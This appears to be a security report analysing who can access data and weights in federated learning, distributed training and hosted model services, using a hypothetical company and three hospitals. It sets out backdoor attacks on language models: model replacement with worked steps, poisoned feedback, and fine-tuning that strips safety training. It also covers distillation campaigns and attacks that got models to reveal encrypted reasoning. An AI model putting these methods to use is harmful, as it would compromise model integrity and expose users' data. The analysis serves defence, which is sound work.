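Some projects train models over the internet on machines whose owners don't know each other. In November 2024, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights that contributors on three continents helped train. It was trained with data parallelism, and each site held a complete copy of the weights. Nous Research's Psyche network, which began training a model with 40 billion weights in May 2025, also uses data parallelism. Contributors could copy the models, but the developers intended to publish them anyway.

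Pluralis splits the model into a pipeline so that no contributor holds all the weights. But if the pipeline had eight parts, eight colluding contributors, one from each part, could assemble the whole model. One person could do the same by joining under several names and running a machine for each part. Dang and colleagues list such false identities, called Sybils, among the threats to distributed training.

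These projects can train on public text, so keeping the data secret is usually less of a concern. It is harder to check that strangers have done their work correctly. A participant might send random numbers to save computing time, or subtly wrong ones to damage the model. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that existing systems for pipeline training over the internet don't check the activations and gradients that machines exchange. Its method routes all traffic between parts of the pipeline through trusted "verifier" machines, which can find and exclude dishonest contributors. The paper reports a test with 128 machines in different places.

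The verifiers also belong in the threat model because they can read every activation and gradient that passes through them, and a dishonest verifier could change these values or exclude honest contributors. A project using this design no longer has to trust every contributor, but it still has to trust whoever runs the verifiers.

Another way to check work is to give the same task to several machines and compare their answers. Politis and Pappas tried this with three machines, one of them dishonest, and flagged any answer that differed from the group by more than 2%. The honest machines' answers were almost identical, while the dishonest one's were off by as much as 59%. The check caught the dishonest machine all 2,256 times. They tested only large errors, so an attacker who stayed within 2% might have gone unnoticed. The method also takes three times the computing power, and it fails if one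 person secretly controls two of the three machines.

Prime Intellect avoided some of this overhead in INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025. Contributors ran the model to produce practice answers, and the company used a method called TOPLOC to check that each answer came from the right model. In Politis and Pappas's comparison of such methods, TOPLOC needs only 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens. But TOPLOC can only check that a model was run correctly, not that gradients were calculated correctly, so it could not check the work of a stranger who trains part of the model.

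## Federated learning

In federated learning, the parties that hold the data also do the training. Hospitals A, B and C keep their patient records, and each trains a copy of the model on its own computers. Company M runs a server that combines the copies into one model and sends it back to the hospitals.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the standard federated learning algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train on the photos and typed text on people's phones without copying that data to a data centre. They call each phone a client, and a hospital can also be a client. Training takes place in rounds.

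1. M chooses the clients for the round and sends them the current weights.
2. Each client trains on its own records, often for several passes.
3. Each client sends M an update, which is either its new weights or the change from the old ones.
4. M averages the results and starts the next round from there.

Clients with more records count for more. If client *k* has *n*ₖ records and returns the weights *w*ₖ, and the clients in the round have *n* records altogether, the new weights are

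*w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ

Suppose a model with a single weight starts the round at 3, and the hospitals return 3.8, 3.2 and 3.5. If each hospital has 10,000 records, the average is 3.5. If A had 20,000 instead, its result would count for half and the average would be 3.575. M can't see the records to count them, so a hospital could gain influence by overstating how many it has.

Averaging the clients' models works only if they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but better than either when they had started from the same weights. M therefore has to send every hospital the current model in every round.

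Training for several passes before averaging reduced the number of rounds by 10 to 100 times, compared with sending a gradient after each step.

### The hospitals' table

The table shows direct access when M runs the server, writes the training program and gives the finished model to the hospitals. "Partial" again means indirect access.

| Party | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
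|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three hospitals | read, write (own 10,000) | read, write (own copy) | read, write (own update), read (average) | read, partial write | read, write (own) |
| Company M | none | read, write | read (every update), read, write (average) | read, write | none |
| Cloud provider P | none | none | none | none | none |

In federated learning, the hospitals can read M's weights, whereas they could only query the model when M trained alone. They can also change their updates directly, instead of influencing the model only through their records. Marchal and colleagues write that the server does not have access to any training data, so M would no longer have access to the records.

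### Administrators, analysts and users

In M's row, everyone at the company counts as one party. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four points at which someone could gain access to a federated system.

| Point of access | Who has it | What a malicious person could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Client | anyone with full control of a client's machine | read what the server sends in the rounds that client joins, and tamper with its training |
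| Server | anyone with full control of the server | read what every client sends in every round, and tamper with training |
| Output models | engineers and analysts | study several models, such as successive versions from runs with different settings |
| Deployed model | the rest of the world | query the model, or read its weights on a fully compromised device |

The division is useful because a system can protect the hospitals from one group at M but not another. For example, if the server adds noise to the average before releasing it, an analyst sees only the noisy average, but the server's administrator can still read each hospital's update.

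Analysts have their own row because they may see many models. If M trained one model with hospital C and another without it, an analyst could compare the two to learn about C's patients. Avent and colleagues suggest giving each person only the information their job requires. An analyst who decides whether a model is accurate enough to release might need only a yes or no, not the weights or the records.

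The table lists engineers as people who receive models. It omits the engineers who write the program that runs on the clients, although they may have the widest access.

### A few institutions or millions of devices

Avent and colleagues call a federation of organisations "cross-silo" and a federation of phones or other devices "cross-device".

| | Organisations | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | usually 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
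| Participation | can join every round | 50 to 5,000 per round, most of them only once |
| Identity | the server knows each client | the server has no client identifiers |
| Reliability | almost always available | 5% or more drop out during a round |

Google has used federated learning for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". Neither company can vet the owner of every phone. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) argues that with millions of participants it is impossible to ensure that none are malicious.

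M can sign a contract with each hospital and exclude one that misbehaves. But a hospital takes part in every round, so it sees every version of the model and can choose the best moment to attack.

Some conclusions about federated learning hold for only one of these settings. Marchal and colleagues consider an unavailable client a minor problem because the server can replace it from a large pool. That is true of phones, but if hospital A left, M would lose a third of its data.

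In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different facts about the same people, as a hospital and an insurer might. They exchange intermediate results during training instead of whole sets of weights, so an analyst would need to draw up a separate table for this setup.

### Does the server have access to the training data?

M's server stores no patient records, but it receives updates calculated from them, which can reveal some of what they contain. In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a model has one weight for each word in the dictionary, and a client sends the gradient for all its text. The gradient is zero for every word not in the text, so the server can list the words that are. If a hospital trained such a model on a single patient's notes, a nonzero gradient for "HIV" would show that the notes mention it.

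Few modern models are this transparent, though gradient inversion can recover records from some of them. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update never contains more information than the raw data and generally contains much less. This limit does not protect the hospitals, because the raw data is the most that anyone could leak. Avent and colleagues acknowledge that basic federated learning gives no formal guarantee of privacy. M's entry for training records should therefore be "partial read".

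M may also be able to read the records through the training program. In the typical system that Avent and colleagues describe, clients download this program from the server along with the weights. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) point out in *DataGuard* that the organisation running the server usually owns the program too, and that the program has full access to the records. Ordinary access controls can stop a program from opening a file, but they don't control what it does with a file it is allowed to open.

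M's program sends M an update in every round, whereas a supplier who hides records in a finished model has to wait for access to that model. Each update has 400 megabytes of space. At 15 bits per patient, the ages and blood pressures of all 10,000 patients at hospital A would take up less than 19 kilobytes. A thumbnail of every scan, with 50 × 50 pixels and 4 bits per pixel, would take up 12.5 megabytes. The program could send both in one round using about 3% of the update.

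If the hospitals run M's program without checking it, M's entry should be "read", even though the records never leave the hospitals as files. The server has no access to training data only if the updates reveal nothing about individual records and someone the hospitals trust has checked the program.

### Checking the server's program

Each hospital could review the program itself, but Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Pilots to Production*, a report on several working federations, that this duplicates effort and produces uneven reviews. A single central reviewer would be a bottleneck, and everyone would have to trust it. They prefer a system in which the publisher and independent reviewers sign each version of a program, and each site decides whose signatures it accepts. A signature shows that the code was approved by a reviewer, who may still have missed something.

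Sanjaya and colleagues object to relying on reviewers because someone would have to verify and sign the program again after every change, and because tools for analysing code often depend on the programmer being honest. Their alternative, DataGuard, adds a small circuit to the chip that does the training. The circuit clips gradients, adds the noise that differential privacy requires and tags the result as safe. The program can perform any calculation on the records, but the device releases only tagged data and stops when it reaches a privacy limit set by the data owner.

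In simulations of four chip designs, DataGuard slowed training by less than 0.3% and increased the chip's area by less than 0.01%. Nobody has yet reported using it in a working federation. The hospitals would have to wait for chips that include it, and would still have to trust the chipmaker and their own system software. Each hospital would also add its own noise, which usually makes the model less accurate than if a trusted server added noise once to the average.

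### Inference in other arrangements

Marchal and colleagues also claim that federated learning is "the only training paradigm" that exposes training data to inference, meaning reconstruction from what training produces. They compare it with centralised training and with distributed training on many machines. In both of those, by their account, the central server already has the records, so it has nothing to infer.

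Federated learning is the clearest case of a machine receiving values computed from the training records without the records themselves, because its purpose is to put the central server in that position. The middle machines in a pipeline and the server in split learning receive intermediate values without the records, so, like the central server, they could try to infer the records.

A central server that holds every record is a greater privacy risk than a federated learning server that has to reconstruct them.

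Clients can also make inferences about each other's data. Marchal and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious client trains a second model, called a generator, to imitate another client's data. The attacker uses the shared model to evaluate the imitations, and sends back updates designed to make the shared model better at evaluating them. Hospital A could try this against B and C without M's help.

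### Secure aggregation

M needs only the average of the updates, so the hospitals can hide their individual updates. In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and the masks are 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to M |
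|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | − 2 − 6 | −7 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

M receives 11, 8 and −7. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the sum is the true total, 12. M divides by three to get the average update, 4.

A real update needs a mask for every weight. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes how two clients can use Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on a single secret, from which each generates the same long list of random numbers. Real systems also calculate modulo a fixed number, as in secret sharing, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the update.

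Masks can't protect hospital C's update if M colludes with both A and B. A and B tell M that their updates were 4 and 7, and M subtracts these from the total, 12, to get C's update, 1. No cryptography can prevent this, because M is supposed to learn the total. If only A colludes, M learns that B's and C's updates add up to 8. A can work this out without M's help, since it receives the average and knows its own update.

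A larger federation hides each client's contribution better, but only if the other clients are real. In a federation of phones, M could fill a round with fake clients it controls and include only one real phone.

### Servers that lie

Secure aggregation becomes more complicated when a client drops out. Suppose C's connection fails after A and B have sent 11 and 8. M has a total of 19, but the true total for A and B is 11. The other 8 comes from the masks that they share with C, which no longer cancel. Each hospital therefore gives the others shares of its secret key at the start. If a hospital drops out, the others can use these shares to help M reconstruct and remove that hospital's masks.

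A malicious server can exploit this rescue procedure, as *FederBoost* (2020) explains. M receives −7 from C but tells A and B that C has dropped out. They help M reconstruct C's masks, 2 and 6, and M adds these to −7 to get C's update, 1.

The standard protocol, which Google researchers published in 2017, prevents this by adding a second, private mask that each client chooses alone. If C's private mask is 3, C sends −4 instead of −7. For each client, M can ask the others to help remove either the shared masks or the private mask, and an honest client never helps with both. If M lies about C dropping out, it can add 8 to −4 and get 4, but it doesn't know how much of that is C's private mask. *LightSecAgg* (2021) notes that the private mask also protects a client whose message is only late.

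M could still collect both kinds of help by telling some clients that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists consistency checks as one of the protocol's five rounds of communication, and notes that clients stop if too few of them remain.

FederBoost assumes that its participants are large organisations that will not drop out, so it can omit most of the steps for handling dropouts. Three hospitals could do the same and repeat a round if one lost its connection. In a federation of phones, dropouts happen in every round, and LightSecAgg identifies reconstructing masks as a major bottleneck.

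A malicious server could also interfere in ways that the masks don't address.

- **Swapping keys.** The hospitals exchange public keys through M's server. If M replaced them with its own, it would know every mask that A used and could subtract 5 and 2 from 11. The hospitals should confirm each other's keys by another route.
- **Sending different models.** M could send B and C weights that keep a whole layer switched off, so that their updates to that layer and the ones before it are zero. The total for those layers would then be A's update alone. The hospitals can detect this by comparing checksums of the models they receive. That would not help if M sent the same harmful weights to everyone, as the malicious server in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiments might do.
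- **Writing the masking program.** If M's program also adds the masks, M can leave them out or make them predictable. Secure aggregation protects the hospitals from M only if they run masking software that they have a reason to trust.

Avent and colleagues recommend layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose everything. For example, M could run the secure aggregation server inside an enclave. They also prefer that clients send an enclave updates rather than raw records, because an attacker who broke into the enclave would learn less. The hospitals could add a little noise to their updates before masking them, so that M would receive only a noisy total.

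### Replacing the model

In federated learning, a malicious hospital can directly choose the model weights it submits, so it doesn't have to poison its records and rely on training to produce the weights it wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the resulting attack model replacement.

Suppose one weight in the shared model is 0.50, training has nearly finished, and hospital A wants it to be 0.80. If A submitted 0.80 and the others submitted 0.50, the average would be only 0.60, so A submits a value above 0.80 to raise the average to its target.

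1. A trains a backdoored model in which the weight is 0.80, a change of 0.30.
2. A multiplies the change by three, because there are three hospitals, and gets 0.90.
3. A adds this to the old weight and submits 1.40.
4. B and C have little left to learn, so each submits 0.50.
5. M calculates (1.40 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.80.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the general rule that an attacking client with *n*ₖ of the round's *n* records multiplies its change by *n* / *n*ₖ. The attack is exact only if the honest clients leave the weight unchanged, so timing matters. If B and C had submitted 0.56 and 0.58, the result would have been about 0.85.

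Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. One attacker in one round could insert a backdoor that worked every time. In the word prediction task, which had 80,000 participants, 8 attackers succeeded 50% of the time, while matching that rate by poisoning data alone took 400. Ordinary features, such as a racing stripe on a car, could trigger the backdoors, so nobody had to alter the picture later.

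*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as effective but less realistic in practice. It considers it more plausible that an attacker would send smaller harmful updates over many rounds, although a backdoor from a single client may fade as the other clients continue training.

Which attack is more realistic depends on the federation. If M selected 1,000 phones per round from 10 million, the owner of one phone would have about a 10% chance of being selected at all in 1,000 rounds, and could not choose the round. Hospital A takes part in every round and can wait until the last one to attack. Its main difficulty is that M, if it could see the individual submissions, would probably notice one of 1.40 next to two of 0.50.

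### Clipping and robust averaging

M can limit how far any one client moves the model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes norm clipping, in which the server scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.10, M would reduce A's change from 0.90 to 0.10, and the average would move only from 0.50 to about 0.53.

The same paper describes an attacker who adapts by training the backdoor within the limit, so that clipping does not change the update. In the example, A could repeat a change of 0.10 for nine rounds and reach 0.80, if B and C did not move the weight back. Clipping therefore works best against an attacker who rarely takes part, such as the owner of one phone.

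M could also replace the average with a calculation that ignores extreme values. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers three well-known rules of this kind.

- **Median:** M takes the middle value for each weight. For 1.40, 0.50 and 0.50, that is 0.50.
- **Trimmed mean:** M discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which again gives 0.50.
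- **Krum:** M compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours.

All three rules would defeat A's submission of 1.40, but they are weaker when honest hospitals disagree. Suppose B submits 0.44 and C submits 0.56 because they treat different patients. A can then set the median to any value between 0.44 and 0.56. Li and colleagues describe attacks designed for each rule. In one, the attacker measures how much normal updates vary and keeps the shift in its own update within that variation.

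Krum can help an attacker. It keeps only one client's update each round, so an attacker whose update is chosen controls the model for that round without having to scale up the update to outweigh the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective.

These rules also tend to discard honest clients with unusual data. If only hospital C treats tuberculosis, its updates will differ from those of A and B in the way the rules treat as suspicious. The model might then fail to learn the disease, even though C's patients may have been a reason to form the federation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that median rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ.

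### Inspecting hidden updates

Secure aggregation and robust averaging are hard to combine. The median of the hospitals' true updates, 4, 7 and 1, is 4. The median of the masked values that M receives, 11, 8 and −7, is 8, which is no use as an estimate of the true median. Masking also prevents M from clipping large updates, because M cannot measure their size.

*SAFELearning* (2021) observes that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any weights. If A's update were 400 instead of 4, M would see that the total was odd but not which hospital was responsible. M might not notice a subtler attack, because it may have no records of its own to test the model on. The hospitals could run tests and report the results, but ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor.

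Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubt that inspection would solve the problem. They trained attackers' models to perform the backdoor task while looking normal to a chosen detector, and these models evaded even relatively sophisticated detectors. Inspection still limits what the attacker can do and lets M trace an obvious attack to its source.

Some methods can check updates without revealing them to M. An enclave could inspect each update and release only the average. Avent and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that it followed a rule without revealing its data. A proof that an update was below the size limit would let M enforce clipping, but it would not detect a small, carefully designed backdoor. In a larger federation, M could also divide the clients into groups and compare the groups' totals. Smaller groups make an attacker easier to find but hide each honest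 client less well.

The hospitals should therefore hide their updates from M if they mainly fear M. If they mainly fear each other, they may prefer to let M check the updates for attacks.

### Federations without a server

Hospitals that don't trust M could train without it by using peer-to-peer federation, in which clients send their models to each other and average what they receive. Each client usually communicates with only a few neighbours, and the clients' models gradually become the same over many exchanges (Avent et al.).

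The connections between clients determine whose models each client can read. If the three hospitals formed a chain, with A connected to B and B connected to C, B would receive the models of both the others and so have most of the access that M had as the server. If all three were connected to each other, each would have this access. Marchal and colleagues consider inference a greater threat in this arrangement, because clients share their models with many others they may not trust. They also think tampering with the averaging is more likely, since any client can do it. For example, A could send one model to B and a different one to C.

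Masks can help here too. Each hospital could send its masked update to the other two, and all three would add 11, 8 and −7 to get 12. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* adapts the server-based protocol to this setting. Each client gives every other client a share of its private key in case it drops out.

Federated learning without a server can still have a central party. Avent and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the model, algorithm and settings, and find out why training fails when it does. If M did this and wrote the program, it could still copy the records without running a server.

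### Copies of the model

Every hospital receives the full model in every round and can keep it. Marchal and colleagues warn that clients can easily steal the model and share it with others. If M planned to sell access to the finished model, three other organisations would be able to do the same. A hospital could also search the weights for information about the other hospitals' patients.

M can stop sending new versions of the model to a hospital that leaves the federation, but it cannot take back the last version it sent. Kotevska and colleagues describe TraMark, which marks each client's copy so that M can query a leaked copy to identify which client it came from. They report almost perfect identification in a small demonstration with ten clients and a standard set of photographs. Tracing leaks in very large models remains an open problem.

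Marking copies also conflicts with a defence against malicious servers. If M sends each hospital a slightly different model, the hospitals can no longer compare checksums to check that they all received the same one.

### Federations in operation

Kotevska and colleagues report on federations among US national laboratories and health researchers. In one federation, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos trained language models with up to 70 billion weights. They first divided a set of recent scientific papers among the three sites, then moved the system to classified machines and trained on proprietary data that the laboratories could not pool.

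The sites shared only weights, and each site opened its own encrypted connection to the server. Kotevska and colleagues still describe the weights as a remaining risk, which the laboratories manage with other controls and a review before releasing anything.

The clients ran on login nodes, the computers that a supercomputer's users connect to and submit jobs from. An access table for this federation should therefore include the other users of those nodes until someone has checked that they cannot read the clients' files.

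In another project, four supercomputers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on chemistry problems, with a different type of problem at each site. After eight rounds, the loss on test problems had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model did better than any site's own model. Sites with different data therefore had a good reason to cooperate, although discarding unusual updates might have removed some of that benefit.

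The health projects ran on cloud servers, under privacy laws in the United States and Canada. Their greatest difficulties were contracts, approvals and incentives.

The report shows that large organisations can run federated learning in practice, but it gives much less evidence about how well the data was protected. Kotevska and colleagues state that nobody has validated a way to measure how much the shared weights leak at this scale, and that the newer privacy methods they review have worked only in controlled tests. Most of their evidence also comes from US government laboratories, which share security rules and often software. A hospital joining a federation with strangers could not assume the same conditions.

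## Deployment and fine-tuning services

Once company M has a finished diagnostic model, it has to decide where to run it. The choice affects who can copy the weights, who sees the patients' scans and who could change a diagnosis before a doctor reads it.

### Where the model runs

Marchal and colleagues compare three arrangements. M can keep the model on a central server that answers queries, copy it to the hospitals' own devices, or split it across several machines if it is too big for one. The table lists direct access and uses "partial" for what a machine could work out from activations.

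| Arrangement | Party | Weights | Inputs | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | Company M | read, write | read, write (all) | read, write (all) |
| Central server | Hospital A | query | read, write (own) | read (own) |
| Copied to devices | Company M | read, write (until it sends the copies) | none | none |
| Copied to devices | Hospital A | read, write (own copy) | read, write (own) | read, write (own) |
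| Split between layers | First machine | read, write (its layers) | read, write | none |
| Split between layers | Middle machine | read, write (its layers) | partial read | none |
| Split between layers | Last machine | read, write (its layers) | partial read | read, write |
| Split between layers | Hospital A, which sends the scan | query | read, write (own) | read (own) |

Copying the model to devices protects the hospitals' scans, which M no longer receives, but lets every hospital study M's weights. Marchal and colleagues give the example of a malware detector installed on many computers. An attacker can adjust a malicious program until their own copy of the detector fails to flag it, and the program will then probably get past the other copies too.

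M could deliver the weights inside an enclave on each device to give the hospitals only query access. It would still struggle to limit the number of queries, because they would never pass through its server. A hospital with its own copy could also change the predictions, which matters if someone else relies on them, such as an insurer that pays for pneumonia treatment.

When M splits a language model between layers, the data on the middle machines can reveal the text. Attackers in the split learning experiments recovered most of a text from activations. Marchal and colleagues consider the data on these machines meaningless, which is too optimistic for language models. A language model also generates one token at a time, and each new token returns to the first machine as input, so that machine receives the answer as well as the question. If M instead split individual layers across machines,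 each machine would have access to part of the input and part of the prediction.

### Copying a model through its answers

A user with query access can sometimes build a copy of the model. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction. Suppose M also offers a simple risk score, calculated as 0.02 × age + 0.01 × blood pressure − 2. A user who knows the form of the calculation but not its three numbers could work them out with three queries.

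1. The user enters 0 for both values and gets −2, which is the constant.
2. The user enters an age of 1 and a blood pressure of 0, and gets −1.98. The weight for age is therefore 0.02.
3. The user enters an age of 0 and a blood pressure of 1, and gets −1.99. The weight for blood pressure is therefore 0.01.

This would be harder if M returned only "high" for scores of 0 or above and "low" for the rest. The user would have to search for the points where the answer changes, such as age 50 at a blood pressure of 100 and age 40 at 120. The user could find each point in about seven queries by halving the range of ages each time. The line through the two points is enough to reproduce M's answers, but not the scores behind them.

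Neural networks have too many weights for this method, so attackers try either to recover a component of the model or only to imitate its behaviour. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of attack.

Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that recovered the last layer of a language model, which turns a list of activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so every set of scores is a mixture of a limited number of patterns. By collecting many sets of scores, an attacker can count the patterns and reconstruct the layer. Researchers did this to OpenAI production models for less than $20, and estimated that attacking a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would cost less than $2,000. The attack needed detailed token probabilities, and providers later restricted access to them.

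An attacker who can see only a model's text outputs can still imitate it by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three other developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

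Anthropic competes with these companies, and its account doesn't measure how much their models gained. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that imitation mostly copies a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities. The campaigns suggest that some developers still think the answers are worth collecting on a large scale.

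Limits on individual accounts offer little protection against such campaigns. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query can look plausible on its own, so the provider has to look for patterns across many requests. Resellers make this difficult by mixing the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

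Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Any such estimate depends on how well the company recognises distillers' traffic. M has an easier task because it has three known customers and can ask a hospital why it has suddenly submitted 50,000 scans.

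### Reading a model's hidden reasoning

Many language models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and some providers hide these steps from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) explains that the steps can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them valuable for training a copy of the model.

OpenAI tested whether a model's exact reasoning is more useful to someone copying the model than the summaries users normally get. It trained two copies of the same model on another model's work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the exact reasoning generally produced better results on cybersecurity tests after the initial fine-tuning. After further training, that advantage remained only when the copy could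 use the largest amount of computing tested, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. With less computing, the copy trained on summaries did better.

The reasoning was hard to hide because OpenAI gave users an encrypted copy of it. Tom's Hardware describes this arrangement and one way to attack it.

1. The service encrypts the model's reasoning and sends the encrypted block to the user's software, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it.
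2. The user's software returns the block with the next request, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning.
3. An attacker instead takes the block to a different conversation and asks the model there to reveal what it contains.

An attacker without the encryption key can still query a model that can read the encrypted contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the people behind one campaign did not break the encryption or access stored conversations. On 24 and 25 July 2026, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded.

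Independent researchers found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. One weakness that OpenAI closed would have let someone who already had another user's encrypted block recover its contents, so the problem also affected customers' privacy.

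OpenAI reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results come from the company's own automated tests, which may not include every method a determined attacker would try.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference exploits models' tendency to give more confident answers about records they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classic method, which uses "shadow models" that imitate the target. An insurer with a copy of a patient's scan could use this method to find out whether the scan was in M's dataset.

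1. The insurer collects similar scans and trains 20 models, ten with the patient's scan in the training data and ten without.
2. It submits the scan to all 20. Suppose the models that trained on it are 97% confident on average, and the others 82%.
3. It submits the scan to M's model. If M's model is 96% confident, the scan was probably in the training data.

The attack is much weaker against large language models because they train on so much text, often with few passes, that each record affects the model less. Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which attacks on initial training data did barely better than guessing. Many earlier successes came from flawed tests. For example, if all the training texts date from before 2023 and all the comparison texts from after it, an attack can separate them by date without detecting anything the model memorised. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) also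 notes that overlap between training texts and other texts makes the signal hard to isolate.

These results shouldn't reassure M. It would train its model on each of 30,000 records about 100 times, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that small, heavily repeated datasets are at greater risk. An attacker can also combine weak signals from many records. Hospital A could do this to check whether M had trained on the hospital's 10,000 records without permission. None of the membership inference studies that Zhou and colleagues collected tested the attack on a commercial service.

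M can weaken both membership inference and model stealing by returning less detail. If it returned only the label "pneumonia", the insurer would no longer see the difference between 97% and 82%. The insurer could still test how much it had to alter the scan before the label changed, but that would take many more queries. Rounding to the nearest 10% would be less effective, because the two averages would still differ, at 100% and 80%.

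Hosted language models often make a similar compromise. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), common services return probabilities for at most 20 tokens at a time. This limit hides most of the scores that would help an attacker reconstruct the model's last layer, but the returned probabilities may still reveal how confident the model was in the text the attacker is checking. Confidence scores are also useful to doctors, because a 51% chance of pneumonia calls for different treatment from a 99% chance.

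### Fine-tuning on a provider's service

Suppose M also wants a language model that summarises clinical notes. It can't afford to train one, so it uploads 5,000 of hospital A's notes, with example summaries, to provider L. L fine-tunes a model it already hosts and lets M query the fine-tuned model.

| Party | Fine-tuning records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
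|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company M | read, write | none | none | query, partial write | read (own) |
| Provider L | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

M has less access to the model here than when it handed a training job to cloud provider P, because P returned the weights and L keeps them. L also receives every note that doctors later submit for a summary. If L closed M's account, M would lose access to the model.

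A fine-tuning provider has reason to distrust its customers, because their training data changes the behaviour of a model that the provider hosts. Zhou and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and spending less than $0.20. Other researchers encoded harmful examples so that the examples passed the provider's checks. Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so the provider should test the fine-tuned model as well as the uploaded data. The provider can limit the damage by storing each customer's changes separately from the model that other customers use.

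Anyone who can query the fine-tuned model may also have indirect access to A's notes. Differential privacy would reduce that risk, but only L can apply it, because L runs the training. The only protection M can apply itself is to remove names and other details before it uploads the notes, which it should do anyway because L can read them.

M also can't be sure which model answers its queries. Zhou and colleagues report that in mid-2024, researchers compared commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the original weights and found measurably different answers at 11 of the 31 access points they tested. M can't make this comparison because L never releases the fine-tuned weights. M could ask the model a fixed set of questions on the first day and repeat them every month, but this would reveal only later changes, not a model that was wrong from the start.

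### How users become data sources

If M retrains on doctors' corrections, a doctor with only query access, such as one at hospital B, can add records to the training data.

1. The doctor submits a scan, and M's server stores it with the prediction.
2. The doctor accepts the prediction, corrects it or gives it a rating.
3. M selects stored cases and uses the doctors' responses as labels.
4. M's storage platform adds these cases to the training data.
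5. M retrains the model and deploys the new version to every hospital.

Doctors at hospital A who query the new version may also be able to learn something about B's patient, whose scan B sent only for a diagnosis. B should therefore ask M whether it keeps scans and whether it trains on them.

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, warns that users could do harm by giving malicious answers high ratings. An attacker could get a chatbot to produce a harmful answer and then rate it highly, in which case the provider's own model would have written the poisoned text. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that poisoned human feedback can plant a backdoor.

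Some poisoning experiments needed only a few hundred examples, so M should record how many examples each user contributes. A limit per account would work for doctors whose identities the hospitals have checked, but less well for a public chatbot, where one organisation can control thousands of accounts, as in the distillation campaigns.

M could ask a second doctor to confirm each correction before training on it. It should also record which account supplied each case, so that it can remove all of an account's cases if the account turns out to be malicious. If the model runs on the hospitals' own devices, M receives cases only if the software sends them back.

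### Six kinds of attacker and five boundaries

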